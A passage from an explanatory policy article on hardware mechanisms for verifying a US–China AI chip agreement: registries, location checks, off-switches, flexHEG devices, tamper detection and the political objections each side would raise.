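| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Who is responsible for each chip | Near-term |
| Location check by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Whether a developer trained a model as declared | Needs research and development |
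| Off-switch on the chip | Whether the chip still has permission to run | Needs research and development |
| Shared control | Whether every government has approved a training run | Speculative |

Inspectors can check a chip registry by counting the chips at a data centre. If the registry lists 100,000 and they count 99,000, the owner has to explain the missing thousand. But inspectors cannot be everywhere, and a count does not show what the chips were used for last month.

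Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a coded question, and a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to Beijing, but not what it was being used for.

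The methods that reveal more are less mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. To prove how it trained a model, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training and let inspectors rerun selected stretches to check that the results match. The inspectors would need to use a computer that both sides trusted.

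An off-switch could use a small share of a chip's transistors. In one design, the chip would have 10,000 security blocks, each needing a new digital licence to keep working. At 40,000 transistors a block, they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Nobody has yet built such a chip and tested it against physical attack.

*Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more general device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. This processor could either report whether the chip had followed agreed rules or prevent it from breaking them. Reports are useful only if other countries will punish a government that stops sending them. If the processor enforced the rules, even a smuggled chip could not carry out a forbidden training run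 unless someone had broken the seal.

Neither version can detect a hostile purpose, because the processor has information only about the computation. Hardware could therefore support a limit on the size of training runs or a requirement to run safety tests, perhaps even in military data centres, but it could not support a ban on military use.

### Could China trust the hardware?

Chinese officials would have to accept a foreign device inside some of their most important computers. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a hidden flaw in a sealed case might be even harder to find, because the science of physical protection is less developed than cryptography.

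They would prefer engineers from both sides to design the device together and justify every choice. If the two blocs could not manage that, each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. A back door in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The authors suggest this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. But a hidden trigger in one side's processors could then cause a disagreement and lock the other side's data centres.

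Both sides would also have to watch the factory. If testers take apart one device in every thousand, the chance that they examine at least one of *n* tampered devices is

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of getting caught is about 10 per cent with 100 tampered devices, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 3,000. A government that needed thousands of them for a secret training run would probably get caught, but one that only wanted to steal a powerful model might need to tamper with a single device.

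The hardware does not have to be perfect. A well-equipped government can open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari recommends requiring that tampering leave evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

### An order for 100,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 100,000 H200s, about the most that American licences have allowed a single buyer, and a Chinese factory orders an EUV machine. At present, the company might get its chips if the American and Chinese governments both approved, but it would have no promise of more next year. The factory would not get its machine, because the Dutch government does not license exports of EUV machines to China.

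A certificate from Trager's organisation would exempt the company from any ban on uncertified countries, but the United States could keep its separate military controls. The factory would still need a Dutch licence. Under O'Keefe's plan, both orders would probably fail unless the members had already admitted China.

Under Belfield's agreement, a certified China could buy H200s and newer chips. 100,000 chips running at the speed MIRI's researchers assume for an H100 would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days. The company would have to assess the risks of such a run beforehand, and perhaps get its government's approval, but the plan sets no upper limit on the size of a run. China might still be unable to buy EUV machines, because Belfield wants the controls to cover the most advanced chipmaking equipment and promises certified countries only chip imports.

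MIRI's draft would normally allow the chip sale too, as long as the chips went to a declared facility. Training on them would reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three hours, so the company could not train a model much better than existing ones. It could still run existing models on the chips for years, which would be commercially valuable. The factory would need American consent for its EUV machine.

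A Chinese technology company would gain more from Belfield's agreement, but a Chinese government that mainly feared an American breakthrough might prefer MIRI's, because it would put the same limit on American AI companies.

### What Washington would fear

American critics could first point to the chips that China already has. MIRI's researchers estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. One million H100s have more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. The smuggled chips have no flexHEG and are not in any registry, and their owners would be reluctant to declare them without an amnesty.

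Inspectors might not find all the hidden chips. The researchers think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. At their assumed speed, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 12 days, and 100 chips could complete it in four months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the 1,000 chips more than three years. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit on training compute much more easily than a low one, but a high limit would permit much more powerful models. MIRI proposes whistleblower protections, interviews with researchers and restrictions on research to address this problem.

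China could also join, buy chips for several years and then leave. Belfield points out that its stockpile would soon be too old for training the best models. But a million H200s would remain useful for running models long after the last delivery.

MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, four times the NPT's notice period, and a departing country would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. A threat to bomb Chinese data centres is hardly credible because China has nuclear weapons. The researchers mention gentler options, including switches that let each power shut off the other's chips, and data centres in third countries that could seize the hardware. Third-country hosting is the most familiar of these ideas,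 since Chinese companies already rent computing power in South-East Asia, but Washington has just restricted it.

The objection that the United States would lose its lead is harder to answer, and MIRI does not try to. Its researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the lead in models may have been fairly small. The lead in computing power is much bigger, and Belfield's agreement would let China close it by buying chips. The United States could ask for a cap on Chinese purchases, as it did with the H200, but then a certificate would no longer guarantee equal treatment.

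American companies would have their own objections. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors could look only at randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

### What Beijing would fear

An off-switch would give whoever controlled the licences power over Chinese banks and hospitals. Ansari thinks engineers could develop remote shutdown with more research, but calls its political prospects speculative because importing countries would resent the power it gave to chip producers. Requiring several governments to agree on a shutdown would reduce fears about this power, but if China had a veto, it could block a shutdown when it broke the rules. If it had no veto, it would be giving the states that now restrict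 its imports control over its data centres.

MIRI's draft would also gather China's chips into a limited number of declared sites. MIRI's researchers say one reason is that others could more easily monitor and disable the chips there. Chinese generals could reasonably see the declared sites as a list of targets. American generals would have the same objection, so the requirement would burden both countries equally, but that would not make it more attractive.

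Beijing would have to decide whether to accept inspections in return for an American promise. A treaty should be more reliable than an export licence, but the United States could still withdraw from it. In 2019 it left its 1987 missile treaty with Moscow, citing Russian violations, although the treaty had no expiry date.

### Starting with something smaller

MIRI's researchers also sketch a gradual path, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. The two governments would then confidentially share the locations of their data centres for the most consequential AI systems and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only in the third stage. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on in Shenzhen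 are closer to the start of this path than to a deal on chips.

Chip sales could offer another starting point. Aarne and Petrie expect hardware checks to be used early on to show that buyers in distrusted countries are keeping to their export licences. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could be used for a trial. Nvidia could add a location check, and the buyers could let inspectors count the chips. In return, the United States could guarantee supplies for several years. Washington would learn more than it does from exporters' certificates, and Ansari considers the methods usable now or fairly soon. But no inspector would visit an American data centre, so China would accept a duty that the United States did not share.
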